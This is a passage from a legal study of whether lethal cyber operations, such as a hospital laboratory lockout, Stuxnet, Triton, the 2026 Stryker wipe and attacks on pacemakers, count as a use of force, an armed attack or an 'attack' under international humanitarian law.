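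The most common test for whether a cyber operation is a use of force borrows a phrase from *Nicaragua*. The ICJ held there that whether a State commits an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border depends on the operation's "scale and effects", and that a "mere frontier incident" would not qualify. The judgment used the phrase only for armed attacks, but the Tallinn Manual extended it to uses of force, and the Netherlands said in 2019 that it saw no reason to do otherwise. Under this test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that qualifies as a use of force.

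The Tallinn experts also listed eight factors that they expected governments to consider. These are predictions of how States will react, not legal criteria. If State A's operators meant to shut down the laboratory, some of the factors support calling the operation a use of force and others count against it.

| Factor | What it measures | The hospital laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm to people and property | One death, no broken equipment |
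| Immediacy | How soon the consequences appear | Within a night |
| Directness | How few steps separate the act from the harm | Several: locked system, missing records, late treatment |
| Invasiveness | How far the operators entered protected systems | Deep inside a public hospital's network |
| Measurability | How well the consequences can be identified | One named patient, whose cause of death may be disputed |
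| Military character | Links with military operations | None, unless the operators were soldiers |
| State involvement | How closely a State is tied to the operation | State A's own operators |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally allows acts of this kind, as it does propaganda | No general permission to disable hospitals |

Severity matters most. The experts considered physical harm to people or property enough by itself, unless it is trivial. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) says measurability is especially hard to satisfy in cyber cases because damage is difficult to quantify. Deaths are an exception in principle, but only if investigators can establish their cause.

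Death and injury are the clearest indicators of a use of force because the test compares cyber operations with conventional weapons, which kill and injure people. If people have died, a government does not have to decide whether a locked database is "damaged". The national positions up to 2022 collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* support this. Italy refers to physical damage, injury or loss of life. Estonia gives the example of an operation against critical infrastructure that causes serious damage, injury or death. The United States said in 2021 that operations which "proximately result" in death, injury or significant destruction would probably qualify.

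The word "proximately" matters when a person dies because a service failed. It means that the death must follow closely enough from the operation. The book chapter *Elements of Use of Force* explains that directness in this context refers to the number of intermediate steps between the act and its physical effect, not to speed. State A could argue that a death is too remote if the causal chain runs through a database, a laboratory technician and a surgeon.

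State B has good answers. Australia considers indirect consequences that were intended or reasonably expected when it assesses whether an operation is a use of force. One of the United States' own examples from 2012 was an operation that disables air traffic control and makes aircraft crash. Those passengers also die because the people responsible for their safety lose information they need. If the surgeon's dependence on the laboratory was as obvious as a pilot's dependence on the control tower, it is hard to see why only the crash should count as a use of force.

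States disagree much more when an operation causes no physical harm. France does not rule out calling such an operation a use of force, and would consider who carried it out, how far they intruded, what they intended and what they targeted. It suggests that penetrating military systems to weaken French defences could be enough. The Netherlands leaves open the possibility that a very serious financial or economic impact could qualify. Italy says it is controversial to count lost functionality as force, but that modern societies' reliance on computers could justify doing so. Brazil urged caution in 2021, noting that no State was generally understood to have accused another of breaking the ban on force by a cyber operation.

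### Whether one death is enough

A cyber operation that kills one person is probably a use of force. In March 2018 Britain told the UN Security Council that Russia had unlawfully used force against it by poisoning Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Nobody had died at that point, and the intended victim was one man. If a government can call this a use of force, it can also call it a use of force when another State uses code to kill one patient.

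An armed attack is harder to establish. Schmitt (2012), in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*, argued that the kind of harm should matter more than the amount, because the ICJ had never said how much harm was needed. He proposed that any action causing death, injury, damage or destruction should qualify. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the ICJ did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. The American position, which applies the same threshold to a use of force and an armed attack, leads to the same result.

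However, strong authority supports the view that a use of force can kill without being an armed attack. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission held in 2005 that clashes between small infantry units at a border were not armed attacks even when soldiers died. The Tallinn experts also seem to have become stricter. Schmitt's 2013 *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* treated any use of force that injured or killed persons as sufficient, while the 2017 edition refers to an operation that seriously injures or kills "a number of persons". France holds that a use of force is not an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and a single death, though irreversible, is a limited effect.

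An adviser to State B would be safest calling the laboratory death a use of force but not an armed attack. State B could then protest, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council. It could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a State may use to make a wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. Most lawyers think countermeasures must not involve force. Judge Simma argued in *Oil Platforms* that a State could answer smaller uses of force with limited force of its own, but Schmitt rejects this.

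Even if the death made the operation an armed attack, State B could use force only as far as defence required. The operation was over by the time technicians restored the laboratory four days later. To use force after that, State B would need evidence that State A was continuing or preparing similar operations, because self-defence does not cover punishment.

A campaign is easier to classify than a single death. On the American estimate discussed earlier, forty hospital outages might cause about twenty deaths, though perhaps no more than one at any hospital. The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim may add up smaller incidents if they are related and come from the same attacker or from attackers acting together. Twenty deaths would support a claim of self-defence far better than one, provided State B could prove that one State was behind all forty operations.

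### Stuxnet and Triton

No State has publicly treated a death caused by code as an armed attack, so real incidents can only test parts of the framework. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, is the leading case of physical damage without deaths. It infected the controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, and made many of the centrifuges fail by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges were lost. Press reports attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally accepted responsibility.

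The 2013 manual treats Stuxnet as a use of force if a State was responsible, an easy conclusion given the destroyed machines. Its experts disagreed about whether the damage also amounted to an armed attack, with some considering that it did unless the operation was lawful as anticipatory self-defence. They were also divided over whether the damage was serious enough to start an international armed conflict. Given this disagreement over 1,000 wrecked centrifuges, a State that relies on one indirect death should expect the same, although governments may well react more strongly to a killing than to property damage.

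The Triton malware is closer to the subject of lethal code, although it harmed nobody. In 2017 intruders installed it in the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system is a separate set of controllers that shuts a process down before it explodes or releases toxic gas. Whoever controls it can prevent the shutdown, and with access to the ordinary controls as well, they could cause the accident. An apparent mistake in the intruders' code tripped the safety controllers, which stopped the plant as designed, and investigators found the malware.

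Triton caused an unexplained shutdown at a plant, which most States would not call a use of force, but it was potentially as serious as bombing the plant if expected effects count. Several national positions allow expected effects to be considered. Australia looks at what an operator intended or could reasonably expect. Britain includes conduct that "would have" the effects of a physical attack, and the American position of 2021 covers an "imminent threat" of death or injury. An adviser relying on these texts would have to show what the intruders planned. Malware that could disable a safety system is evidence of capability, but the intruders might have been preparing for a possible war.

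Article 2(4) also bans the threat of force, but that ban is hard to apply to hidden malware. Japan describes a threat as a State indicating that it intends to use force unless another State gives way. The Triton intruders hid their code and demanded nothing. If a State was responsible, the best-supported finding would be that it violated Saudi sovereignty by interfering with the plant's safety system and causing the plant to shut down.

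### The wiping of Stryker's systems

On 11 March 2026, somebody wiped computers and phones across Stryker, a medical technology company based in Michigan. The United States had been fighting Iran since 28 February, when it and Israel launched joint strikes. A group called Handala claimed responsibility for the wiping and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries (Krebs on Security, 2026). Stryker's website listed employees in 61 countries, so at least the group's country count looks inflated. The company has not confirmed the number of devices.

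The method is also partly uncertain. An anonymous source told Krebs on Security that the intruders had used Intune, a Microsoft service for managing staff devices, to send an ordinary remote-wipe command to all the devices. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the American financial regulator on the same day, reported no sign of ransomware or malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) later corrected this, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread.

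The cyberattack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The company said that shipping delays had forced the rescheduling of some operations planned for the week of 16 March that used implants made for individual patients. *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, published by Becker's, repeats a Bloomberg report that staff had already prepared a man in Boston for hip surgery when a bone-graft kit failed to arrive. According to MassDevice, a trade publication, Stryker told the regulator on 9 April that its factories were fully operational again and that the incident had materially affected its first-quarter results.

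The devices in hospitals kept working, and Stryker said its connected and life-saving products were unaffected and safe to use. Patients waited longer for surgery because their operations depended on orders placed with the manufacturer. None of these accounts reports a death, so the case can be used to test the rules on digital dependence, but not their application to a fatal outcome.

#### Who was behind it

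On the first day, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks already regarded Handala as one of several online personas of a hacking group linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains which it said the ministry had used, one of them to claim credit for a "destructive malware attack" on an American medical technology multinational. The announcement does not name Stryker, but the date and description match.

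This supports a link to the ministry but does not prove every step. The Justice Department alleged that the ministry controlled the site where Handala boasted of the hack, and tied the four sites to a common pattern that included destructive operations. It did not publish evidence of who sent the wipe command or on whose orders, and it did not find that Iran was responsible under international law. In *Cyber Intel Brief*, written for the security company Dataminr, Miller-Osborn (2026) has high confidence in the link between Handala and the ministry. She has only low to moderate confidence in reports that a named senior official commanded the unit, because they rest on a single Telegram statement and uncorroborated secondary reporting.

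When the US Treasury later sanctioned members of a different hacking team in August, it said that the ministry "directs several networks" of hackers, as Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*. That makes it more plausible that the ministry also directs Handala, but it does not prove that the ministry instructed Handala to carry out this operation.

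#### How attribution changes the answer

Suppose first that officers of the ministry carried out the wipe. Iran is then responsible under Article 4 because they belong to an organ of the State, and nobody needs to prove effective control. It makes no difference that they were intelligence officers and not soldiers. An international armed conflict already existed, and the operation was strongly connected with it. Handala described the operation as revenge for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February that killed at least 175 people. The message that the Justice Department quotes gives another motive, cyber operations against Iran and its allies, but this also concerns the conflict. IHL therefore governed the operation. Whether it was an "attack" and what protection a maker of medical devices enjoys are separate questions.

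On this version of the facts, the Charter thresholds matter little, because the wipe did not start the fighting and whether Iran was entitled to use force depends on the war as a whole. The group's explanation would not help Iran establish that entitlement, because retaliation for a past strike is not self-defence.

If Handala was a private group that worked with the ministry, Iran would be responsible if the ministry had ordered the wipe or had effective control over it, but not merely because the ministry paid the group or ran its website. Article 11 would be a weak alternative because adoption requires a State to acknowledge the conduct as its own, and a ministry that claims credit under a false identity has hidden its role. Since the conflict was already international, showing that IHL applied would not require meeting the overall-control test.

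Third, the hackers may have acted alone out of sympathy for Iran. The wipe would then not be Iran's act, although Iran might have failed in its duty of due diligence if it knew about them and let them continue. The hackers could still be subject to IHL. ComplexDiscovery's *When Hacktivists Join the Fight* discusses a Cyber Law Toolkit scenario about a loose collective of this kind. Its members are civilians and do not form a party to the conflict, but IHL binds anyone who conducts hostilities. American prosecutors could charge the hackers under domestic law in any event.

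The classification depends on when the operation took place as much as on who carried it out. If the ministry had carried out the same operation in January 2026, before the war, it is doubtful that the wiped devices and late deliveries would have started one. Most States would not have classified them as a use of force, though France and the Netherlands might have considered it. The United States would have had grounds to claim that the operation violated its sovereignty, based on the cost and scale of the lost functionality, and could have responded with countermeasures.

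The applicable rules also depend on the victim State, so one command could breach different obligations towards two States. Stryker's largest base outside the United States is in Ireland, where, according to news reports, staff devices went blank and the company sent home more than 5,000 workers. Ireland was not fighting Iran. If Iran was responsible, IHL would still limit how it conducted the operation as part of its war with the United States, but Ireland's complaint against Iran would rest on sovereignty and the other peacetime rules.

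An adviser assessing Handala's later operations would need to check again whether an armed conflict still existed. *From FBI chief to US jails*, a Gulf News article by Stephen N R, describes American and Iranian forces as still "locked in a military confrontation" in December 2026, when reports emerged that the group had stolen data from American jails and sent them bomb threats. Another headline on the same page refers to what Iran might do "if war resumes", suggesting that fighting had paused. A pause in fighting does not by itself end an international armed conflict, which generally lasts until military operations have ended for good. The adviser would therefore start by assuming that IHL still applied, and then examine how a threat to a jail was connected with the war.

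### Two common errors

Many public statements about cyber operations confuse technical attribution with legal attribution. An analyst can match code to an earlier intrusion, trace a server or even identify the operator, but a lawyer still has to connect that person to a State under one of the rules on responsibility. In 2020 the United States sanctioned a Russian research institute for its connection with the Triton malware, and in 2022 it published an indictment of one of the institute's employees. Even if a court convicted him, Russia's responsibility would still depend on whether the institute was an organ of the State, exercised governmental authority or acted on Russian instructions. The United States has published no full analysis of this question.

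The standards of proof differ as well. A security company's "high confidence" is its own judgment of the evidence, and a criminal conviction concerns an individual. The ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence for accusations of exceptional gravity against a State. A government does not need a court's permission to take countermeasures, but it breaks the law itself if it takes them against the wrong State.

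Commentators make the other error when they call any lethal outage at a hospital a war crime. The Düsseldorf and London cases were suspected or apparent crimes by extortionists, and IHL did not apply because there was no armed conflict. Applying IHL in peacetime would weaken the protection of patients, even though "war crime" may sound like the graver charge, because IHL's proportionality rule tolerates some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target and peacetime law does not. If State A killed a hospital patient while disabling a military computer in a country with which it was at peace, it could not justify the death by pointing to the military gain.

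## Deciding whether the operation was an attack under IHL

Suppose States A and B are already at war when State A's operators lock the hospital laboratory's system. IHL applies, and the adviser has to decide whether the operation was an attack, because the rule of proportionality and most of the duties of precaution apply only to attacks. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of "violence against the adversary". The operators only typed commands, and nothing in the hospital exploded or broke.

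### From violent acts to violent consequences

The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol were thinking of physical force. Three of them, Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, wrote in a 1982 commentary that the definition of attack excludes propaganda, embargoes and other non-physical psychological or economic warfare. Read literally, the definition would also exclude cyber operations.

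But a literal reading of "violence" would also exclude poison gas. A soldier can open a canister without force, yet nobody doubts that gassing an enemy trench is an attack. Gas is violent because of what it does to the people who breathe it. The Protocol's other rules support this reasoning, since they deal mainly with results. Proportionality concerns civilian deaths, injuries and damage, and the special limits on attacking dams and nuclear power stations apply when "severe losses" among civilians may follow.

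Lawyers read Article 49 as covering acts with violent consequences. According to the CCDCOE's online overview *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, it is widely accepted that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to kill, injure or destroy. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Liivoja writes that nobody seems to publicly defend the view that a cyber operation can never be an attack, though he allows that some silent States may hold it.

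The word "adversary" does not limit attacks to those on enemy soldiers, because the Protocol also forbids "attacks" on civilians. An operation can be an attack even if the attacker does not want to hurt anyone. Some lawyers argued before the International Criminal Court in the *Ntaganda* case that an attack requires a purpose of causing harm, but the CCDCOE reports that such arguments have found little support.

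### How much harm is enough

Governments and scholars disagree about whether an operation that disables something without hurting anyone is an attack. Liivoja arranges their views from the narrowest to the broadest. The narrowest is the text of Rule 92 in Tallinn Manual 2.0, which requires expected physical harm to people or objects. Most of the Tallinn experts hold a slightly broader view, which also counts failures that require new parts. Others count any disabling of a system, even if no part needs replacing. The broadest view also counts corrupting or destroying data when every system still works, and is linked to the idea that data can itself be an object.

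Biggio and Kastelic call a reading of "attack" restrictive if it requires physical harm, which includes a failure that requires new parts, and expansive if disabling the system can be enough. Technicians restored the laboratory system from a backup, so if State A's planners had good reason to think no patient would suffer, the lockout would be an attack only on an expansive reading.

The ICRC favours the broad reading, partly because the Protocol's definition of a military objective refers to objects whose "destruction, capture or neutralization" brings a military advantage. This wording suggests that the drafters saw disabling an object as one way of attacking it. Critics reply that the definition only covers what commanders may attack, once they have established that an operation is an attack. The ICRC's argument from the purpose of the rules is stronger. Ireland makes the same argument,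 using the example of a party to a war that disables a civilian electricity, banking or communications network. On a narrow reading, essential rules protecting civilians might not apply to that operation.

Israel bases its position on past practice, pointing out that States have never regarded certain kinds of electronic warfare, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks. It sees no special rule for cyber operations. For example, jamming temporarily makes a radio station useless, but armies do not treat it as an attack on the station. Even France, which reads "attack" broadly, accepts the analogy with jamming and does not count taking a propaganda website offline as an attack.

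Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, argues that "attack" must at least include operations that significantly interfere with how things function. He expects States to abandon the narrow reading as their societies depend more on networks. He also suggests that States with superior cyber forces may prefer to keep the law ambiguous, so the change may not be quick.

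### What governments have said

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 States whose national positions mention attack. They classify twelve as expansive and six as restrictive, while the other six either do not explain the term or say it needs more study. The twelve expansive States are only about 6% of the UN's members. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* (Kozyulin, 2026), a review from the Russian foreign ministry's academy, finds no well-established criteria for calling a cyber operation an attack.

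States whose positions share a label can differ in what they require for an operation to count as an attack. The table applies eight positions to the laboratory lockout, assuming the planners reasonably expected no harm to patients. "Kinetic" here means using conventional physical force.

| State | What makes an operation an attack | The laboratory lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (2020) | Expected death, injury or physical damage that is more than trivial | Not an attack |
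| Denmark (2023) | Expected death, injury or physical damage, including foreseeable secondary effects | Probably not an attack |
| Ukraine's defence ministry (internal paper, described in 2026) | Death, injury, physical damage, or a loss of function that requires new parts | Not an attack |
| New Zealand (2020, updated 2025) | Death, injury or physical damage, "including loss of functionality", equivalent to that from a kinetic attack | Disputed |
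| Japan (2021) | May include destroying or neutralising military targets, depending on the circumstances | Uncertain |
| France (2019) | The system stops providing its service, even temporarily, and the enemy has to act to restore it | An attack |
| Germany (2021) | Harmful effects on systems, information, objects or people, but not mere intrusion or copying | An attack |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Expected death, injury or damage, which includes disabling a system temporarily or reversibly | An attack |

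Some of the classifications behind the count are debatable. Biggio and Kastelic's restrictive group consists of Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand. Britain asks whether an operation has the same or similar effects as a kinetic attack. Bombing a laboratory also stops it from working, so Britain could count loss of function as a similar effect without changing its wording.

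New Zealand's position is less clear. Biggio and Kastelic take its phrase about lost functionality to mean permanent and irreversible loss, whereas the CCDCOE and Schmitt list New Zealand among the States that count loss of function more generally. New Zealand's updated statement, *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), keeps the phrase without explaining it. Moving New Zealand to the other group would change the count to thirteen against five.

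Japan says only that causing a medical institution to lose functionality "may constitute a violation" of IHL. Biggio and Kastelic cite this as an example of an attack, but the violation could instead be of the special protection of medical services, which does not depend on the definition of an attack.

Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the defence ministry's international law division, describes the Ukrainian paper in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). She calls the paper's threshold a middle position between the view of most of the Tallinn experts and a broader reading. By Liivoja's account, however, most of those experts already accepted the same threshold.

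Zavorotko applies the threshold to the operation that cut off service to about 24 million subscribers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for two days in December 2023. She considers it plausible to call the operation an attack, but she does not identify any parts that Kyivstar had to replace. A better argument is that the operation also disabled relays for air-raid alerts. In a country under missile fire, planners should expect that people who receive no warning may die. If the planners could foresee that the alerts would fail, the operation was an attack even on the narrowest reading of the term.

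### When the planners should expect a death

As the Kyivstar case suggests, the disagreement about lost functions matters much less when a death is reasonably foreseeable. Schmitt finds agreement that an operation is an attack if its foreseeable consequences include death or injury, even if the operation causes them indirectly. His examples are an operation against a power grid during a winter storm, when people may die without heating, and one that causes starvation by targeting a food supply chain. The ICRC gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation against the grid cuts their hospital's electricity.

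The CCDCOE names Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the States that explicitly count foreseeable indirect harm. States with more expansive readings, such as Costa Rica and Ireland, also start with expected death, injury and damage, then add loss of function. A few governments have avoided the question. Brazil asks for more reflection on the definition, and the Netherlands declined to enter what it called a "technical debate". But no State has denied in a published position that a cyber operation is an attack when its planners should expect it to kill.

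Denmark's government statement, which Kjelgaard introduces in *Denmark's Position Paper*, comes closest to addressing the laboratory case. Denmark does not generally regard data as an object, so deleting a database is not in itself an attack. But if the deletion foreseeably kills someone, Denmark accepts that the operation may be an attack and that the person killed can count as its target. Denmark, which has one of the stricter readings of Article 49, would therefore call the lockout an attack if the operators could foresee that a patient would die without his antibody records.

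Israel and Denmark would classify the operation as an attack because of the expected death. France would classify the lockout as an attack regardless, because technicians had to restore the system, and would consider the expected death when weighing the civilian harm against the military gain. Lawyers from a coalition that includes both France and Denmark can therefore classify a lethal operation without agreeing about loss of functionality, as long as they agree on what the planners could foresee.

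### How likely and how close the death must be

The CCDCOE notes that there has been little discussion of what "reasonably expected" requires in the definition of an attack. It also warns against simply borrowing the foreseeability standard from other rules of IHL. Israel has given one of the more precise definitions. In the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, it says such consequences must be "anticipated with some likelihood of occurrence" and have "adequate causal proximity to the act".

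"Some likelihood" must mean more than a bare possibility, or almost any power cut would be an attack, because someone could always fall in the dark. But it does not appear to mean "more likely than not". The American mortality estimate is about one death for every two hospitals hit by ransomware. If those deaths are randomly distributed, the chance of at least one at any given hospital hit is about 40%. A planner would struggle to argue that this falls short of "some likelihood". However, the estimate comes from attacks that disrupted whole hospitals, and the risk from locking one laboratory system might be lower or higher, depending on which patients were there.

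Israel illustrates causal proximity with the example of a power cut at a military airfield that the planners expect to bring down an aircraft. The power cut may qualify as an attack because it is "a link in a chain" that the planners expect to end in physical damage. The power cut alone would not qualify, because Israel does not consider mere loss of functionality enough. Denmark uses a similar example, in which an operation disables a military air traffic control system and foreseeably causes deaths or substantial damage. It calls destruction a "foreseeable secondary effect" and does not separately require proximity.

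Both governments would classify the airfield operation the same way. Whether they would agree about the laboratory depends on what Israel means by "adequate". If the term limits the number of steps between the code and the death, State A can argue that a missing record, a technician, a surgeon and an existing bleed are too many. But the airfield example also has several steps: the power fails, the runway lights or navigation aids go out, the pilot lacks information he needs, and the aircraft crashes. In German law and some other legal systems, an "adequate" cause is one that ordinarily tends to produce that kind of result. On this meaning, Israel's requirement would add little to foreseeability, and an operation against a laboratory that supplies matched blood would easily satisfy it.

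State A might also blame the death on the surgeon's decision, citing Israel's statement that damage does not depend on how the other side "chooses to address" a lost function. But that statement is about whether physical damage exists. It most naturally applies to a victim who replaces working equipment and then calls the expense damage. It does not mean that a planner may ignore how doctors will predictably react when they have no records.

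The two formulas could give different answers when a death comes much later. Suppose State A keeps the laboratory locked for a month and delays hundreds of cancer tests. Doctors could predict that some patients would learn of their illness too late and die a year or two afterwards. Those deaths are foreseeable secondary effects, so the Danish approach could treat the operation as an attack. Israel could reply that the deaths lack adequate proximity to the lockout because so much time and so many medical decisions come in between.

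The wiping of Stryker's systems in March 2026 raises a similar difficulty. France, Germany and Costa Rica would have good grounds to call the operation an attack if it was part of the war with Iran, because it disabled many devices. Israel and Denmark would ask whether the hackers should have expected injury or physical damage. Any harm to patients would have come through disrupted ordering, production and delivery, and planners could reasonably have expected hospitals to postpone non-urgent surgery. The argument for calling the operation an attack would be much stronger if hospitals had relied on Stryker for something that emergency patients needed the same day.

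A commander needs to know whether an operation is an attack before ordering it. In discussing causation in the law of war generally, OUPblog argues that those involved must be able to judge conduct quickly and clearly, without a court that may take months to establish the facts. It adds that the later consequences of a cyber operation are especially hard to trace. A fixed limit on the number of causal links between the operation and the harm would be quick to apply, but it would exclude a well-documented risk to patients merely because a computer and a doctor stand in between. A more sensible test is what informed planners would have expected with the information available to them.

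### Three versions of the laboratory case

Suppose first that the operators had watched the hospital's network for weeks and had seen the wards request matched blood. They knew that some patients could not safely receive the emergency units, but locked the system anyway. This is an attack under every published definition, even if the operators only wanted to embarrass State B's government and hoped that the surgeon would find blood elsewhere. The surgeon's dilemma does not make the death too remote from the operation, because the operators had every reason to expect that a doctor would face it.

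In a second version, the operators knew that the system belonged to a hospital laboratory but never asked what patients needed from it. They honestly expected some delays and extra paperwork. That expectation does not help them much, because the word "reasonably" makes the test objective. Switzerland says that a responsible actor should generally be able to assess the potential impact of its actions. Any military doctor could have told the planners that hospitals need their laboratories to transfuse some patients safely, and by late 2026 they could also have read the studies of deaths during hospital outages.

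The planners would have a better answer if they had checked and found good evidence of a backup. General confidence that hospitals can always go back to paper would not be enough. Perhaps the hospital had recently tested an offline copy of its antibody records, but the copy failed that night for an unrelated reason. The planners might then have reasonably expected inconvenience but no deaths. On those facts, Israel would not call the lockout an attack, although France still would.

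In the third version, the code was meant for an army's stores system. It reached the laboratory because a contractor had connected the two networks a day earlier, against the rules and without telling anyone, and no feasible check would have revealed the connection. For Israel and Denmark, the patient's death does not make the operation an attack, though the operation might be one if the planners expected physical damage at the army depot. France would classify it as an attack from the start if the army had to restore its stores system. French planners would therefore have had to take all the required precautions, but the unforeseeable death would not have counted among the expected civilian losses.

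Planners cannot rely on this version merely because they did not know which hospital their code would reach. If they release self-spreading code or disable a network that soldiers and civilians share, harm to some civilians may be foreseeable even when the individual victims are not. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, malware erased modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. According to Zavorotko, nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider lost internet access, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Anyone planning a similar operation now has notice that its effects can reach civilians in other countries.

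The operators' knowledge can also change during an operation. The laboratory stayed locked for four days. If State A's operators learned on the first morning that a patient had died and others were waiting for blood, they could no longer claim to expect no harm from keeping it locked. Even if locking it the night before was not an attack, the decision to continue deserves a separate assessment based on what they knew by then.

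### Foiled operations and unforeseen deaths

Under Rule 92, whether an operation is an attack depends on the effects its planners could expect if it worked, even if it fails. According to Zavorotko, an operation in April 2022 used malware called Industroyer2 to try to cut power to about two million people in Ukraine. The country's computer emergency team and the security company ESET detected the operation at the last minute, and nobody lost power. A blackout on that scale would probably have affected hospitals and people who depend on electrical equipment at home, so there is a strong argument that the operation was an attack even on the restrictive reading.

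New Zealand's statement refers to a cyber activity that "results in" death, injury or damage. An adviser who took this literally could wrongly conclude that failed attempts are not attacks. New Zealand probably did not intend this, because the next paragraph of its statement forbids attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm, which requires planners to assess likely harm in advance.

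A death may make the planners look reckless in hindsight, which can mislead an adviser reviewing the operation. The adviser has to reconstruct what the planners knew, what they could have checked in the time they had and what an informed planner would have concluded.

### Limits on operations that are not attacks

An operation that is not an attack may still be unlawful, since the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to all military operations. Denmark interprets this duty as requiring all reasonable precautions to spare civilians and civilian objects, including essential services and data. The United States said in 2016 that an operation that seizes or destroys enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war, even if it is not an attack.

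Whether distinction applies to operations that are not attacks is more controversial. Biggio and Kastelic say it does, with exceptions for activities such as espionage and psychological operations. France also applies the principles of IHL to operations below its threshold for an attack. But Israel says that the targeting rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality apply only to attacks. Schmitt likewise explains that an operation may block an enemy's civilian media without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects, as long as it is not an attack.

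Three ICRC lawyers whom Schmitt quotes go much further than either side. They read the Protocol as prohibiting operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet services, even if nothing is disabled. Schmitt doubts that States will accept this soon. He proposes that States, without waiting for the law to change, adopt a policy of not significantly interfering with essential civilian services.

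The dispute about distinction has a limited effect in the laboratory case. Even if State A follows Israel's reading and reasonably expects no patient to suffer, it must still take constant care to spare civilians, and its duty to respect and protect medical services applies whether or not the lockout is an attack.

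## Operations that act on the body: implants, medical devices and rigged objects

Code that stops a pacemaker acts directly on the patient and can kill him within minutes, unlike the code in the laboratory case. The planners expect a death, so the operation is an attack under every published definition of the term. The adviser still has to decide whether the enemy was allowed to kill this person and whether the law forbids killing him in this way.

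### Whether an implant is part of the person

IHL divides targets into persons and objects, and no treaty classifies implants as either. A pacemaker is a manufactured product with its own battery and software, which suggests that it is an object. But it works inside the body and the patient may die if it stops, which is a reason to treat it as part of the person, like the heart it regulates. An insulin pump worn on a belt is easier to see as an object because the patient can take it off.

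The legal status of an implant makes almost no difference when an operation kills the person who has it. Shooting a soldier through his helmet is an attack on the soldier, whatever the status of the helmet, and so is sending a fatal command to his pacemaker. The 2013 Tallinn Manual takes this approach to an enemy combatant whose pacemaker has an internet connection and a built-in defibrillator. It concludes that taking control of the device to stop his heart would be lawful, and it discusses the operation as harm to the man, without treating the pacemaker as a separate target.

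Whether an implant counts as part of its owner or as an object matters more when nobody dies. Suppose code permanently disables a cochlear implant, which lets a deaf person hear. If the implant is part of its owner, he has been injured, and the operation is an attack even for Israel and Denmark. If it is an object, those governments might see only a loss of functionality. It seems more sensible to judge the operation by its effect on the man, who can no longer hear.

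Some patients with Parkinson's disease have a neural implant that stimulates part of the brain. Changing its settings could bring back their tremor or alter their mood while the device works perfectly, so an adviser who looked only for damage to the device would find none. Copying data from the implant without changing the treatment, however, would be espionage and not an attack.

### Soldiers, wounded soldiers and civilians

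A combatant does not gain protection by having a pacemaker. Additional Protocol I counts people as wounded or sick only if they need medical care and also refrain from hostile acts, so a commander with a pacemaker who directs a battle remains a lawful target. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), by the US Marine Corps lawyer Sean Price, suggests that an attack on a pacemaker would more probably kill a senior civilian official, since few people on active service have pacemakers. The American military's law of war manual regards some civilian leaders as lawful targets, but an official without a military role has the same protection as any other civilian.

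The commander becomes protected once wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself, provided he stops fighting. If a first command to the pacemaker left him unconscious and the operators knew it, killing him with a second command would be unlawful. The Tallinn experts add that the operators may not stop his heart and revive him several times before killing him, because the extra suffering would have no military purpose.

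An enemy may target a civilian through an implant only while that civilian takes a direct part in the hostilities. For an operation against a single device, the main practical risk is therefore mistaken identity. The operators need good evidence that the pacemaker they have reached is in the commander's chest.

A weapon that sent a fatal command to every pacemaker of one model would be inherently unlawful. IHL bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The Tallinn experts struggled to think of cyber weapons that would break this rule, because most code can be lawful in some setting, such as a closed military network. But pacemakers have no equivalent military-only network, and most people who have them are civilians.

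How realistic such operations are depends on the device. Many implants communicate with outside equipment so that doctors can monitor patients and adjust their treatment, and a weakness in that connection could let an outsider interfere with the device. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of certain pacemakers to fix such weaknesses with a software update. Former vice-president Dick Cheney said in 2013 that his doctors had disabled the wireless function of his defibrillator because they feared an assassination attempt.

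No deliberate killing through an implant has been publicly documented. One could have gone undetected, since a doctor could easily attribute a heart patient's sudden death to his illness. The legal debate rests on hypothetical cases, and no State has had to defend such a killing in public.

### The commander's pacemaker and the ban on perfidy

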